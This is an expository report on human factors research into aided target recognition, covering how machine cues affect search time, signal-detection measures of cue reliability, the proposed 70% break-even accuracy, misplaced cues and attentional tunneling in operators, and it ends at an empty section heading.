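# Cue Reliability, Attentional Tunneling and Trust Calibration in Aided Target Recognition

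## How a machine cue changes the search for a target

Aided target recognition software marks or names possible targets in imagery for a person, who then decides what they are and what to do about them. The imagery can come from a drone's camera, a thermal sight on a vehicle, a radar or a soldier's headset. The mark, such as a box, arrow or highlight, is called a cue. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have run experiments on military cues since at least the 1990s. Much of their evidence also comes from medical imaging and baggage screening, where software marks suspicious spots for a person to judge.

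The operator's role depends on policy as well as engineering. In spring 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies for software that would help gun turrets tell small drones from birds. It required a human in the loop and warned that breaching the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI would lead to disqualification, according to Military Times' *Pentagon turns to AI targeting to help troops shoot drones* (2026). But an operator who approves whatever the software marks can contribute very little.

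### One search from start to finish

An operator searching for military trucks might watch video from her drone as it flies along a valley road. The video shows a tree line, a farmyard and a few dozen vehicle-sized things, including trucks, tractors, hay bales, a shed roof and the shadow of a wall. Without software, she looks at them one after another, zooms in where the shape seems right, and checks for the wheels, load bed and outline of the trucks she knows from her briefing.

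In aided target recognition, a detector scans each frame before the operator does. The detector is usually a neural network, a program trained on many labelled example images. It scores each candidate patch of the frame on how closely the patch resembles the vehicles in those images. The software draws a box around any patch that scores above a set threshold, often with a label such as "truck". The operator's eye goes to the box. She zooms in, compares what she sees with what she knows of the target, and either confirms the target and reports its position or dismisses the box. She may or may not then search the rest of the frame.

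The steps are the same on radar imagery, but a vehicle tends to appear as a cluster of bright points, so she has less of a recognisable shape to use when checking the box.

A box on a hay bale is a false cue. If the detector draws no box around a truck under a camouflage net, the truck is an uncued target. A soldier with a missile launcher at the roadside is also an uncued target if the detector is built to find only vehicles.

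The Army is still developing this arrangement for small drones. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes soldiers watching the video feed manually, for long periods, over large areas of ground. (UAS, for unmanned aerial systems, is the Army's term for drones, and the C5ISR Center is its research centre for communications, sensors and surveillance.) The centre's prototype takes over most of that watching. At an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, the drone launched itself, flew to the area of interest, searched it and sent the targets it detected to a shared map on the Nett Warrior device, which the Army already uses. A squad leader who tried it called it a game changer and liked the idea of choosing which detection to nominate for engagement.

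That is praise from a user at a demonstration, and Lafontaine gives no accuracy figures. The design also changes what the operator sees, because the map shows a soldier only the places where the software found something. To see the rest of the ground, he has to go back to the video.

The centre has since tried the software with an operational unit and revised it in response to soldiers' comments, and it plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. The same engineers are pairing it with software that lets several drones work as a group. Others at the centre are building a lightweight telescope for small drones, designed to work with recognition algorithms "for rapid search and cueing" at longer range, according to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research enables Soldiers to 'see' farther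 through advanced UAS optics*.

### How much time a cue saves

The gain from a correct cue is easiest to see in a simple model of search. Suppose the searcher inspects objects one at a time and stops on reaching the target. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, write the average search time as

ST = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of non-target objects in the field and T is the time it takes to inspect one and rule it out. The formula divides by two because the target is equally likely to turn up early or late, so the searcher inspects half the non-target objects on average before finding it. The constant a covers the time that does not depend on the number of objects, namely the time to make the response and to look more closely to confirm that the candidate is the target.

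When a correct cue leads observers straight to the target, they inspect only that item, and the time falls to a + T.

The values a = 4.6 seconds and T = 0.29 seconds come from an earlier experiment by the same laboratory. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, seated people in the middle of a room with 32 objects made of toy blocks spread over a half-circle in front of them. Each person wore a headset that lays images over the real scene, and had to find one designated object per trial. With n rounded to 32, the formula gives

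- without a cue, 4.6 + (32 × 0.29)/2 = 9.2 seconds
- with a perfect cue, 4.6 + 0.29 = 4.9 seconds

The 24 people included in the analysis took an average of 10.2 seconds without a cue and 4.87 seconds with an arrow pointing at the target. The equations predict the cued time almost exactly but underestimate the uncued time by a second. Solving them for the measured means gives T of about 0.36 and a of about 4.5. The constants are therefore rough, and they describe a search for toy blocks in a room. When the group later used 48 objects and asked for careful checking, the arrow saved about ten seconds, but the older constants predict a saving of less than seven.

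The form of the equation is more useful than its constants. The cue saves T(n/2 − 1), so the saving grows with the number of objects, from nothing with two to about 14 seconds with a hundred, if the constants held that far. A few seconds can matter a good deal. The Pentagon wants its turret project to detect drones beyond 600 metres and engage them at 100 metres or more. A drone flying at the specified 30 metres per second covers the 500 metres between in about 17 seconds.

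A cue also should not change a, because confirming the target takes as long as before. In this experiment, a made up most of the cued time, so an operator who wants to go even faster can only do so by checking less.

The formula above does not cover ground with no target, which is most of what a drone films. The searcher must then inspect every object, which takes nT, twice the inspection time of a successful search. This is also when an operator is most tempted to stop early because the software has marked nothing. A false cue adds time even when the operator catches the error, because she has inspected the wrong object and still has to do an ordinary search.

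The model also simplifies by assuming that people inspect everything in turn. In practice, someone looking for a green truck skips the red ones and does not search the sky. This guided search, as psychologists call it, shortens unaided search and so reduces the benefit of a cue.

### Box, arrow, map and picture

Cues differ in what they tell the operator. A box or highlight marks the suspected target on the display. Gardony and colleagues (2022), in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, describe opaque coloured boxes as the usual display at the time and test a soft glow around the target as an alternative. Boxes and glows help only once the target is in view. An arrow can point to a target outside the field of view, which matters in a headset whose display covers only 43 degrees. A map shows the target's position from above. A picture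 shows what the target looks like but not where it is.

They also differ in whether they are fixed to the world or to the screen. A cue fixed to the world shifts on the display as the head or camera turns, so that it stays on the target or keeps pointing at it. A cue fixed to the screen stays in the same corner of the display whichever way the user looks. In the 2022 experiment, the arrow was fixed to the world, and the map and the picture were fixed to the screen. Average search times were 4.87 seconds with the arrow, 6.67 with the map and 9.21 with the picture, compared with 10.2 with no cue.

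The search formula accounts for that order fairly well. The map, like the arrow, narrows the search to one object, but the user took about 1.8 seconds to turn the view from above into the view from her seat. The picture gives no location, so the user still has to search one object at a time, skipping only those she can rule out at a glance. It does allow a better check, because she compares each candidate with an image in front of her instead of a memory. Placing a screen-fixed cue in the middle of the view instead of about 15 degrees lower saved 2.2 seconds with the picture. It saved no measurable time with the map, which is more cluttered and covers more of the scene behind it.

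Task & Purpose's *Army looks at vibrating seats and '3D sound'* reports that Army researchers are trying non-visual cues to reduce the visual load on drone operators, including sounds that seem to come from a particular direction and vibration in a seat or shoulder pad. The uses they describe are mostly separating radio channels and signalling the aircraft's position, and the experiments on target search deal almost entirely with visual marks.

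In all the trials that produced these times, the target was present and the cue was correct. Warden and colleagues raise the possibility that people followed the arrow or the map blindly, without comparing the object with the one they were supposed to find. When every cue is correct, the data look much the same whether people check quickly or not at all.

### Hits, misses and the threshold between them

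A real detector makes two kinds of error. Each patch of the image either holds a target or does not, and the software either marks it with a cue or leaves it unmarked. A cue on a target is a hit, and a target without a cue is a miss. A cue on anything else is a false alarm, and leaving a non-target unmarked is a correct rejection. Nearly every bale and shed in the valley is a correct rejection that goes unnoticed.

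The same four terms describe the operator's decisions, which can differ from the machine's. If the software boxes a hay bale and she dismisses it, the machine has made a false alarm and she has made a correct rejection. If she reports the bale as a truck, both have made a false alarm.

Signal detection theory, the standard statistical account of detection decisions, separates a detector's sensitivity from its criterion, which a simple count of errors combines. Sensitivity is how well the detector separates targets from non-targets, measured by how far apart their scores lie. If trucks are targets and bales are not, trucks tend to score higher, but the scores overlap, and a well-hidden truck may score below a bale covered with a tarpaulin. The criterion is how much evidence the detector requires before it marks something as a target, which for software is the threshold on the score.

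The detector's sensitivity and criterion can be calculated from the hit rate H, the share of targets that get a cue, and the false alarm rate F, the share of non-targets that get one. If the detector's scores for targets and non-targets follow normal curves of equal width, sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F) and the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. The function z turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The detector is strict when c is positive and lenient when c is negative.

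Suppose two detectors each process 100 patches with a truck and 100 without. Detector A runs at three thresholds and detector B at one.

| Detector and threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strict | 69 | 31 | 7 | 93 | 2 | +0.5 |
| A, middle | 84 | 16 | 16 | 84 | 2 | 0 |
| A, lenient | 93 | 7 | 31 | 69 | 2 | −0.5 |
| B, middle | 93 | 7 | 7 | 93 | 3 | 0 |

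In the second row, for instance, z(0.84) − z(0.16) is 1 − (−1), or 2. Lowering A's threshold from middle to lenient lets it find nine more trucks but adds fifteen false alarms. A cannot match B's 93 hits and 7 false alarms at any threshold, because B is more sensitive and moving a threshold does not change sensitivity.

The strict and lenient versions of A are each right on 162 of 200 patches, but they would affect an operator's search differently. The strict version leaves her 31 trucks to find by herself, while the lenient version sends her to 31 things that are not trucks. Real terrain is also harder than this example because trucks are rare there, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more false cues than true ones. This lowers the predictive value of the cues, which is the share of them that mark real targets.

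### What happens when the cue is imperfect

Some targets will always be uncued, either because the detector missed them or because it wasn't built to look for them. A cue draws the eye to one place, and the time formula includes only the benefit of this. Researchers therefore test whether people find fewer uncued targets with the software than without it. For example, a detector that speeds up the search for trucks could make its user less likely to notice a soldier with a missile launcher.

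A false cue, such as a box drawn around a hay bale, does harm only if the operator accepts it, and she can reject it after checking the image. Experimenters measure how often people reject such cues and whether the most convenient kinds, such as the arrow, are also the hardest to reject.

Trust is a person's attitude that the machine will help in an uncertain situation. An operator who trusts the machine too much stops checking its cues, while one who trusts it too little ignores cues that would have saved her time or shown her a truck she had overlooked. The Army's aeromedical researchers worry mainly about too much trust. *USAARL human-focused research aims to enhance UAS effectiveness, readiness* lists drone operators' overreliance on automation among the biggest concerns in the field. Whether an operator's trust is too high or too low depends on how accurate the machine is, so experimenters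 vary its accuracy and see whether trust changes with it.

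## What reliability means for a cue, and how much of it is needed

Experimenters usually report a machine's accuracy as a single percentage, which they call its reliability. They use the term for several different percentages, which can differ widely for the same detector.

### One detector, four percentages

Suppose the drone operator's software cuts a large image into 1,000 tiles, and 20 of them contain a truck. The detector has a hit rate of 90%, so it cues 18 of the trucks and misses two. It has a false alarm rate of 5%, so it also cues 49 of the 980 tiles without a truck, and the operator sees 67 boxes in total.

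| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 18 of 20 tiles with a truck | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 49 of 980 tiles without one | 5% |
| Percent correct | 18 + 931 of 1,000 tiles | 94.9% |
| Predictive value | 18 of 67 cues | 27% |

A seller could truthfully call this detector 95% reliable, and the operator would find that nearly three boxes in four are wrong. It isn't a poor detector. Its sensitivity is d′ = 1.28 + 1.64 = 2.9, about the same as that of the better detector in the earlier table. Trucks are so rare that 5% of the tiles without one outnumber 90% of the tiles with one. If p is the share of tiles that hold a target, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then

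predictive value = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

With p at 0.02 this comes to 0.018/(0.018 + 0.049), or 27%. If half the tiles held trucks, the same detector would have a predictive value of 95%, although its percent correct would fall slightly, to 92.5%. Experimenters often put a target in half or all of their images because they need enough targets for their measurements, so their volunteers may see far more trustworthy cues than the same software would produce over real ground. To reach a predictive value of even 50% with trucks in 2% of the tiles, this detector would need a false alarm rate of about 1.8%.

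Percent correct is the most common measure, but a program that never cues anything beats the detector on it, scoring 98% because 980 of the 1,000 tiles contain no target. The score also depends on how finely the software divides the image. With 4,000 smaller tiles and the same hits, misses and false cues, percent correct rises to 98.7%, though the operator sees the same 67 boxes. Researchers who work with radar and infrared images often avoid this problem by counting false alarms per image or per square degree of the scene.

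When the software leaves a tile unmarked, the tile has no truck in it 931 times out of 933. An operator who learns to skip unmarked tiles will almost always be right, but she will still miss a tenth of the trucks.

So two experiments with an "85% reliable" aid may differ so much that a habit that helps people in one would hurt them in the other. Suppose each experiment shows people 100 images. In the first, 50 images contain a target, and the aid misses 15 of them but never gives a false cue. Its users can believe every cue but should be wary of the images it leaves unmarked. In the second, only ten images contain a target, and the aid cues all ten along with 15 empty images. Its users can ignore the unmarked images, but they should doubt every cue because only 40% are true.

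In real experiments, aids with the same overall accuracy have differed widely in how many targets they found and how many of their alerts were true. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) tabulated the aids from 12 studies of imperfect automation, and two of them were right 95% of the time. One, from Hitchcock and colleagues (2003), found 40% of the targets, and 40% of its alerts were true. The other, from St. John and Manes (2002), found 95% of the targets, and 66% of its alerts were true.

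### Four boxes on a radar image

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) reports a US Air Force laboratory experiment, one of the few to put a real detection algorithm's cues on real military imagery. An F-15 had collected the images over Florida two years earlier. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes received along the aircraft's path into one detailed picture, here with a resolution of about four feet. Every image contained a Scud missile launcher, a truck of similar layout that could be mistaken for it, and a smaller communications van.

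Twelve volunteers from the air base had to click on the launcher and then rate their confidence from 1 to 6. None had used radar operationally, but nine had taken part in earlier experiments with this kind of image. Each person viewed the same 180 images with and without cues. In the cued block, white boxes marked the four spots the algorithm had scored highest. Observers could switch the boxes off, and could click anywhere in the image.

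In a third of the cued images, no box was on a vehicle. In another third, two boxes marked the launcher and the truck, and in the remaining third, three boxes marked all three vehicles. The algorithm's hit rate for the launcher was therefore 67%. Only one box in six marked the launcher, so the predictive value was 17%.

Across all the images, the boxes made no difference to performance. With or without them, observers found the launcher 79% of the time, had a sensitivity of 1.8, and took about five and a half seconds to answer correctly. Average confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4 with the boxes. See and colleagues found large differences when they separated the three patterns.

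| Boxes on the image | Launcher found | d′ | Time to a correct answer | Confidence (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaided) | 79% | 1.8 | 5.5 s | 4.1 |
| Four, none on a vehicle | 71% | 1.6 | 8.3 s | 3.9 |
| Four, on launcher and truck | 80% | 1.9 | 5.0 s | 4.7 |
| Four, on all three vehicles | 88% | 2.2 | 4.2 s | 4.7 |

With four false cues, observers were significantly less accurate and slower than with no cues, although the drop in d′ was not significant. Accuracy was significantly better with boxes on all three vehicles than in any other condition.

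The last two rows show how little the standard measures can capture. In both, one box out of four is on the launcher, so the hit rate is 100% and the predictive value is 25%, yet accuracy differs by eight points. See and colleagues suggest that operators trust software more when it marks vehicles than when it marks bushes. A simpler explanation is also possible. The briefing had told observers that the best sign of a target was three bright spots close together. Boxes on all three vehicles marked that group, so the observer had only to choose the longest of the three.

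The finding that false cues are worse than no cues is weaker than it looks. The unaided row averages over all 180 images, but each cued row covers a different 60. Images where the algorithm put all its boxes on bushes may also have been harder for people. The average of the three cued rows is within a point of the unaided row, as one would expect if the boxes had no effect and the three groups of images differed in difficulty. The observers saw the same images without boxes, so the researchers could have compared scores with and without boxes within each group, but they compared each group with the pooled baseline.

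The results from individual sites strengthen this doubt. On open ground, observers who saw only false cues found the launcher every time, against 95% unaided. False cues are unlikely to have helped them, so those images were probably easy. At the most cluttered site, with scattered pines and scrub, accuracy was lower with false cues than without them (51% against 63%), and searches took longer (14.5 seconds against 8.6). Observers may have lost that time inspecting four useless boxes, but harder images would also have slowed them down.

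See and colleagues count the extra confidence as a benefit, since an operator has to keep making decisions in difficult conditions. But at the cluttered site, observers with boxes on the launcher and the truck found the launcher in 53% of images and rated their confidence at 4.3, while unaided observers found it in 63% and rated theirs at 3.1. The accuracy figures again come from different sets of images, but a cue that makes people surer without making them more accurate is not obviously helpful, because a person who feels sure has less reason to look again.

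### How many false cues an operator can use

See and colleagues chose four boxes because earlier experiments suggested that people cannot tolerate more than about four false cues per image. In the experiment they review that is closest to a real mission, Jauer and colleagues (1986) simulated radar targeting with and without software that screened the image. The probability of marking the correct target was 0.67 without the software, 0.67 when it gave three false alarms per image, 0.90 with one false alarm and 0.93 with none. Most of the improvement therefore came from cutting false alarms from three to one.

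Fulkerson (1980) varied only the number of false cues. The software always cued the true target and added one, four or eight false cues, which gives predictive values of 50%, 20% and 11%. Compared with having no cues, people were significantly faster and more accurate only when there was one false cue. Four false cues were not significantly worse than one, though, so the study does not show where the benefit ends. Participants said that more than four false cues distracted them and that too few made them uneasy.

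Becker, Hayes and Gorman (1991), in *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, measured opinions rather than performance. People viewed infrared images with symbols marking possible targets, rated the system's tactical value, and then saw where the real targets were. The experimenters combined four hit rates (30%, 50%, 70% and 90%) with four false alarm levels, from 1.5 per square degree of the scene down to 0.167, which meant at most one per image. No system scored above about 60 out of 100. Only two scored above 50, both with the lowest false alarm level and a hit rate of 70% or 90%. In a second experiment, cutting false alarms further to 0.067 per square degree did not improve ratings. Once false alarms were rare, people valued a higher hit rate more.

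The people who gave these ratings had just learned how accurate the system was, which an operator over unfamiliar ground would not know. The radar experiment also suggests that judged value is a poor guide to actual benefit, because its observers felt more confident with boxes that did not improve their score. Still, the ratings and the performance data are both roughly consistent with a comfortable level of about one false cue per image.

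Each radar image in See and colleagues' experiment covered a patch about 600 metres across. Three false cues on a patch that size come to about eight per square kilometre, so at that rate a search of 100 square kilometres would produce about 800. An operator who tolerates three false cues in one image may not tolerate the same density for a whole shift.

### The 70% break-even point

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated that an imperfect aid stops helping when its accuracy falls to about 70%. They collected 16 studies in which people had access to all the raw information and knew that the aid could be wrong. These studies gave 35 comparisons of performance with and without the aid. Each comparison scored +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference, with a few scores of ±2 where a study tested several accuracy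 levels. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's percent correct. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise for the Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether its software for predicting aircraft conflicts was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They used effect sizes, which express the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations. This avoids treating a result that just misses significance as no result at all. They kept nine of the original studies, dropped those without a proper unaided comparison and added three. From the resulting 34 comparisons they estimated

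effect size = 7.11 × (percent correct, as a proportion) − 4.64

which is zero at 65%. That is close to the original figure, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Percent correct accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in effect size. Leaving out the two largest effects, both from St. John and Manes's study, moved the crossing point to 62%.

The pool includes studies of helicopter flight, driving, air traffic control, baggage screening, combat identification and artificial search displays. Only two of these studies found any harm, and they account for all nine negative effects. Both came from the same research group, and in both, people flew simulated aircraft while the aid helped with something other than their main task. Without these two studies, the crossing point could not be calculated.

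Every study in which people searched a display or an image found gains. In Galster and colleagues' (2001) artificial search task, an aid that was 67% correct improved performance by about three standard deviations. Wiegmann and colleagues (2006) found gains of 0.6 to 2.5 standard deviations in baggage screening with an aid that was 78% correct, though fewer than half of its alerts were true. The aids in St. John and Manes's study helped even when they were right 75% of the time and only 23% of their alerts were true. The pooled evidence therefore does not give a break-even point for the work most like aided target recognition. Rein and colleagues had to leave out the best-known experiment on military target cues, by Yeh and Wickens (2001), because it lacked a comparable unaided condition.

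It is also worth asking why a break-even point should exist. A person who combined the machine's evidence perfectly with her own could never lose by having the aid, because she could give a poor aid little weight or none. If her errors and the machine's are independent, the best sensitivity the two can reach together is

d′ (together) = √(d′ (person)² + d′ (aid)²)

Suppose targets are present half the time, and neither the operator nor the aid leans towards saying "target". An aid that is 70% correct, the supposed break-even level, then has a d′ of 1.05. An operator with a d′ of 1.5 is right 77% of the time alone. Together they could reach a d′ of 1.83 and be right 82% of the time, so the aid should still raise accuracy by five percentage points. It sometimes doesn't, which shows that people do not combine the evidence well.

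People often fail to make the best use of an aid, whether it is good or bad. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment in which people worked with an aid that had a d′ of 3 and reported its confidence in each judgement. Their performance was close to that of the least efficient model used for comparison, and they used the aid's evidence much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's. With weak aids, people may instead rely on the aid too much. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) reports that they may go on depending on an aid that is less than about 75% correct, even when they would do better to ignore it.

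Workload is one reason the break-even point moves. Checking a cue takes attention, and someone who is also flying an aircraft has less to spare. All the harm in Rein and colleagues' pool came from people in that position. But people may choose to accept a lower score on the aided task. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) had people look for threats in images while they kept a separate tracking display under control, and found that they accepted some loss of accuracy to give the tracking more attention. Scoring only the threat detection would make the aid look worse than it was.

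Schuler also pooled data from earlier studies and found that people check the raw information more often when the aid is less accurate. A poor aid can therefore slow people down even when it does not make them less accurate. In an experiment by Entin and Entin (1997), which See and colleagues review, an aid with a hit rate of 90% improved accuracy whether its false alarm rate was 10% or 40%. In both cases, decisions took about 25% longer with the aid, perhaps because people had to request its supporting information. An operator with plenty of time would probably accept this delay, but one facing a fast drone might not.

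Task difficulty also matters, because an aid can add little for someone who is nearly always right. Unaided observers in the radar experiment found 95% of the launchers on open ground, but only 63% among the pines. Similarly, Adams (1991) found that an aid that was 90% correct helped people identify ships in infrared images most when the images were badly distorted. An aid that is 70% correct might well help an operator who is right 60% of the time in haze, but do nothing for the same operator on a clear day.

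How useful a given reliability is also depends on the number of possible answers. If targets are present half the time, an aid that is right 50% of the time about whether one is present is no better than guessing. But an aid that is right 50% of the time about which of seven classes a ship belongs to is far better than guessing, which would be right 14% of the time. Weisgerber and Savage (1990) found that people identified ships more accurately with such an aid even when it was right only 50% of the time. In a follow-up with time limits, Kibbe and Weisgerber (1991) found a significant gain only at 70% and 90%.

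The type of error can matter more than the number of errors. Two aids in the pool, both from a 2007 study by Dixon and colleagues, were correct 60% of the time. One detected every event but also gave an alert 80% of the time when nothing was wrong, and people performed more than two standard deviations worse with it than with no aid. The other detected only a fifth of the events but never gave a false alert. People performed one standard deviation worse with it on one comparison and slightly better on another.

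Rein and colleagues found no reliable relation between the benefit of an aid and either its predictive value or its hit rate, so their results do not support predictive value as a better threshold than percent correct. Higher false alarm rates at first went with smaller benefits, but the trend reversed when they removed four extreme results. With so few studies, the data cannot settle whether any of these measures predicts an aid's benefit.

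Even a well-established threshold would be hard to apply, because percent correct depends on which events count. The conflict-prediction software that Rein and colleagues assessed warns controllers when two aircraft will come within five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. The engineers' test set included every pair that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet, and most of those pairs were never going to conflict. The software scored well above the break-even range when correct silence about those pairs counted, and below the range when it didn't. Likewise, the detector in the 1,000-tile example is 95% correct if the 931 empty, unmarked tiles count, and 26% correct if they don't.

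The 70% figure is therefore a reasonable warning to people who must divide their attention, but a poor acceptance test for target recognition software. A buyer would learn more from an experiment comparing operators with and without the software, using the actual imagery and targets about as rare as they will be in use.

### Cues that point slightly off target

A cue can correctly signal a target but mark its position slightly wrong. This is common in headsets, where the display has to line up with the real world as the head turns. An error of 4° moves the mark by about 7 metres for a target 100 metres away, and by about 35 metres for one 500 metres away.

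The usual measures of accuracy can count a useful cue as an error. Engineers commonly count a box as a hit if its overlap with the correct box is at least half of the area the two cover together. If a box is the right size but sits half a width to one side, the overlap is only a third of that area, so it would count as one miss and one false alarm, although the operator would see the truck immediately.

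*Simulating Augmented Reality Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Target Acquisition Tasks* (Graybeal, Nguyen and Du Bosq, 2019) measured how errors in a cue's position affect target acquisition. Eighteen US soldiers used realistic sensor grips to scan a simulated infrared view of a flat, open plain. Virtual people stood in a 60° arc, all at the same distance, and one of them held a rifle. The soldier had 90 seconds to find that person and put the reticle on him. Some trials had no cue. In the others, one marker appeared above a point in the scene and another on a ring that showed which way to turn. The markers were exactly right or off by 1°, 2°, 3° or 4°. Each soldier completed 144 trials, and the study used three distances. The soldiers knew the system would not always be accurate, and they had practised with errors of 4°.

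Soldiers found targets faster with any cue than with none, at every distance. At the closest distance, the imprecise cues saved five to six seconds, and none was significantly slower than a perfect cue. Precision mattered more at the farthest distance, where soldiers had to zoom in to see the target. There, a cue that was 1° off saved 30.6 seconds over no cue and was only about one second slower than a perfect cue. A cue that was 4° off still saved 23.2 seconds, but it was 8.4 seconds slower than a perfect one. Only errors of 3° and 4° were significantly worse than perfect cueing at that distance. Accuracy also improved, as soldiers found the distant target within the time limit in 81% of trials without a cue and in every trial with a perfect one.

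The search model in the previous section suggests why a misplaced cue was still so useful. A cue that may be up to 4° off in either direction leaves 8° to search instead of 60°. The soldier inspects a few people near the mark rather than dozens, so the cue keeps most of its value when the target is close. At longer distances, each degree holds more candidates and each candidate takes longer to inspect, so the same angular error adds more search time.

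For the same reason, no single figure for acceptable precision applies everywhere. In an earlier version of the simulation, where soldiers had a smaller area to search and the sensor turned more slowly, a 4° error at the farthest distance left them doing little better than with no cue. Graybeal and colleagues also cite Monfort and colleagues (2018) as a reason not to assume that an imperfect cue is always better than none.

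The simulation favoured the cues in other respects. The mark never pointed to the wrong end of the arc, every trial had a target, and no trees or buildings hid it. The rifle was easy to recognise once a soldier had zoomed in, and soldiers chose correctly in more than 99% of the trials they finished in time. A cue that was 3° off pointed at an unarmed person, but the soldiers could see the difference and lost only a few seconds moving on to the target. At a range or in weather where they couldn't see it, the same error might put the reticle on a bystander.

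## Attentional tunneling: missing targets the machine did not mark

A cue helps a soldier find the target it marks, even when the cue is a few degrees off. But he may miss an uncued target because a cued location or a display is holding his attention. Researchers call this attentional tunneling.

*Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) follows Wickens (2005) in defining attentional tunneling as attending to one source of information or one task for longer than is optimal, and so failing to notice something else or do another task. It is hard to judge how long is optimal. An operator has to look away from the rest of the scene to check a truck that the machine has boxed, and doing so is not a mistake. To call it tunneling, a researcher needs some reason to think she should have looked elsewhere sooner, such as orders that put another target first.

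### Other ways to miss the same target

Suppose the software draws a box around a truck, and the operator reports the truck but does not report a soldier standing 50 metres away with a missile launcher. Attentional tunneling is only one possible reason for the omission.

The box or its label may cover a person the machine did not mark. This is clutter, and it would hide him from even the most attentive operator. She would see him if the software moved the label.

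She may have looked straight at him without noticing him. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to see something in plain view because attention is on something else. It can happen without machine cues, as when a driver deep in a phone call misses a hazard on the road. Tunneling can cause inattentional blindness, but the term also covers neglected tasks, as when a pilot lets the aircraft drift while studying a display.

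She may have stopped searching after she reported the truck, before she reached his part of the image. Researchers call this early quitting, and its clearest sign is that people also stop searching sooner on images that contain no target.

Automation bias concerns the boxes the machine draws, as when an operator reports a boxed hay bale as a truck without checking it. She could check every box and reject all the wrong ones but still miss a soldier the machine did not box, or she could accept every box unchecked and use the time she saved to find him.

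Clutter and tunneling are hard to separate in a headset, because the symbols that hold attention also cover part of the scene. Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues (2024), in *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task*, varied them independently in a flight simulator. Eighteen military pilots had to keep an aircraft's wings level in cloud while moving their heads to hold a moving cross inside a circle on a simulated helmet display. In half of the runs, the display also showed about 54 distractors that resembled the cross. The distractors did not affect either task, but with the aiming task, pilots more often pushed the stick the wrong way and steepened the bank they meant to correct. They did this 2.8 times a minute with no aiming task, 3.9 times with a circle so large that they hardly ever lost the cross, and 4.9 times with a small circle.

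This display therefore impaired the pilots' performance even though clutter did not. But the experiment had no target cues, and two tasks done at once often interfere, so it is only indirect evidence about aided target recognition.

### A nuclear device near a tank

Much of the later work on target cues builds on an experiment by Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), reported in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*. Eight Army personnel and eight civilians sat one at a time in a small room with hilly terrain shown on three walls. They wore head-tracked glasses that added green symbols to the view, like a see-through helmet display. On each trial they had to find a tank, a soldier or a land mine, without knowing which it would be, while also watching a bar on the display and pressing a button whenever it passed a marker.

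Tanks always had a cue, soldiers never did, and mines had a cue half the time. The cues were never wrong. Each was an arrow pointing towards the target, which turned into an aiming mark, or reticle, once the target came into view.

In two of every 20 trials, the scene also contained a nuclear device. It never had a cue, and it always stood within 15° of a tank or a soldier. The experimenters gave it more contrast with the background than the other targets had and told participants that reporting it took precedence over reporting the others.

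| Target | How often people found it |
|---|---|
| Tanks (cued) and soldiers (uncued) | about 98% |
| Nuclear device near an uncued soldier | 72% |
| Nuclear device near a cued tank | 53% |

People found cued mines much faster than uncued ones, but they did not find significantly more of them. They missed 19 more devices in every 100 when the neighbouring target had a cue (p = 0.002).

Yeh and colleagues conclude that the cue raised people's expectation of where the target was and so kept them from examining the rest of the scene carefully. That may be right, but tanks and soldiers differ in more than their cues. The experimenters also never put the device near mines, which would have been a fairer comparison because only mines appeared both with and without a cue.

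The scene also went dark as soon as the participant reported one target, so anyone who reported the tank first lost the chance to find the device. Participants found the tank faster with a cue, which left them less time to notice the device.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The experimenters placed the device where a person's view would probably cross it on the way to the tank or soldier. If each pass gives a 53% chance of noticing the device, the chance of having noticed it after k passes is 1 − 0.47^k, which reaches 72% when k is about 1.7. So if people with a cue swept past the device once and people without one swept past it 1.7 times, that alone would produce the whole 19-point gap, even if they attended equally well on every pass. Yeh and colleagues counted how many times the tanks, soldiers and mines came into view before people found them, which was sometimes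 more than once, but they did not report this count for the device.

Missing a nuclear device is just as serious whichever account is correct, but the account matters for design. If people miss targets simply because they look at the scene too few times, the remedy is to make them keep searching, and changing the cue's appearance would do little.

Yeh and colleagues tested two kinds of display. Half of the participants had symbols fixed to the world, so the reticle sat on the target and the compass scale lay along the horizon. The other half had symbols fixed to the screen, so the reticle appeared in a set place and showed only that the target was somewhere in view. Participants found 17% more of the devices with world-fixed symbols, and Yeh and colleagues suggest that such symbols draw attention outwards to the terrain. However, the difference was significant only when the device was near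 an uncued soldier. Near a cued tank, where a remedy for tunneling would have to work, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. Participants with world-fixed symbols also made more errors in telling friend from foe, and the Army personnel took 0.6 seconds longer to do it.

Later results on displays conflict. Warden cites a 2003 study from the same laboratory in which more immersive displays made tunneling worse, which would favour hand-held screens over headsets. She also cites several studies in which world-fixed symbols reduced tunneling. In her own experiments with a headset and in virtual reality, participants searched better with world-fixed cues than with screen-fixed ones, and tunneled no more.

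### Cues that are right three times in four

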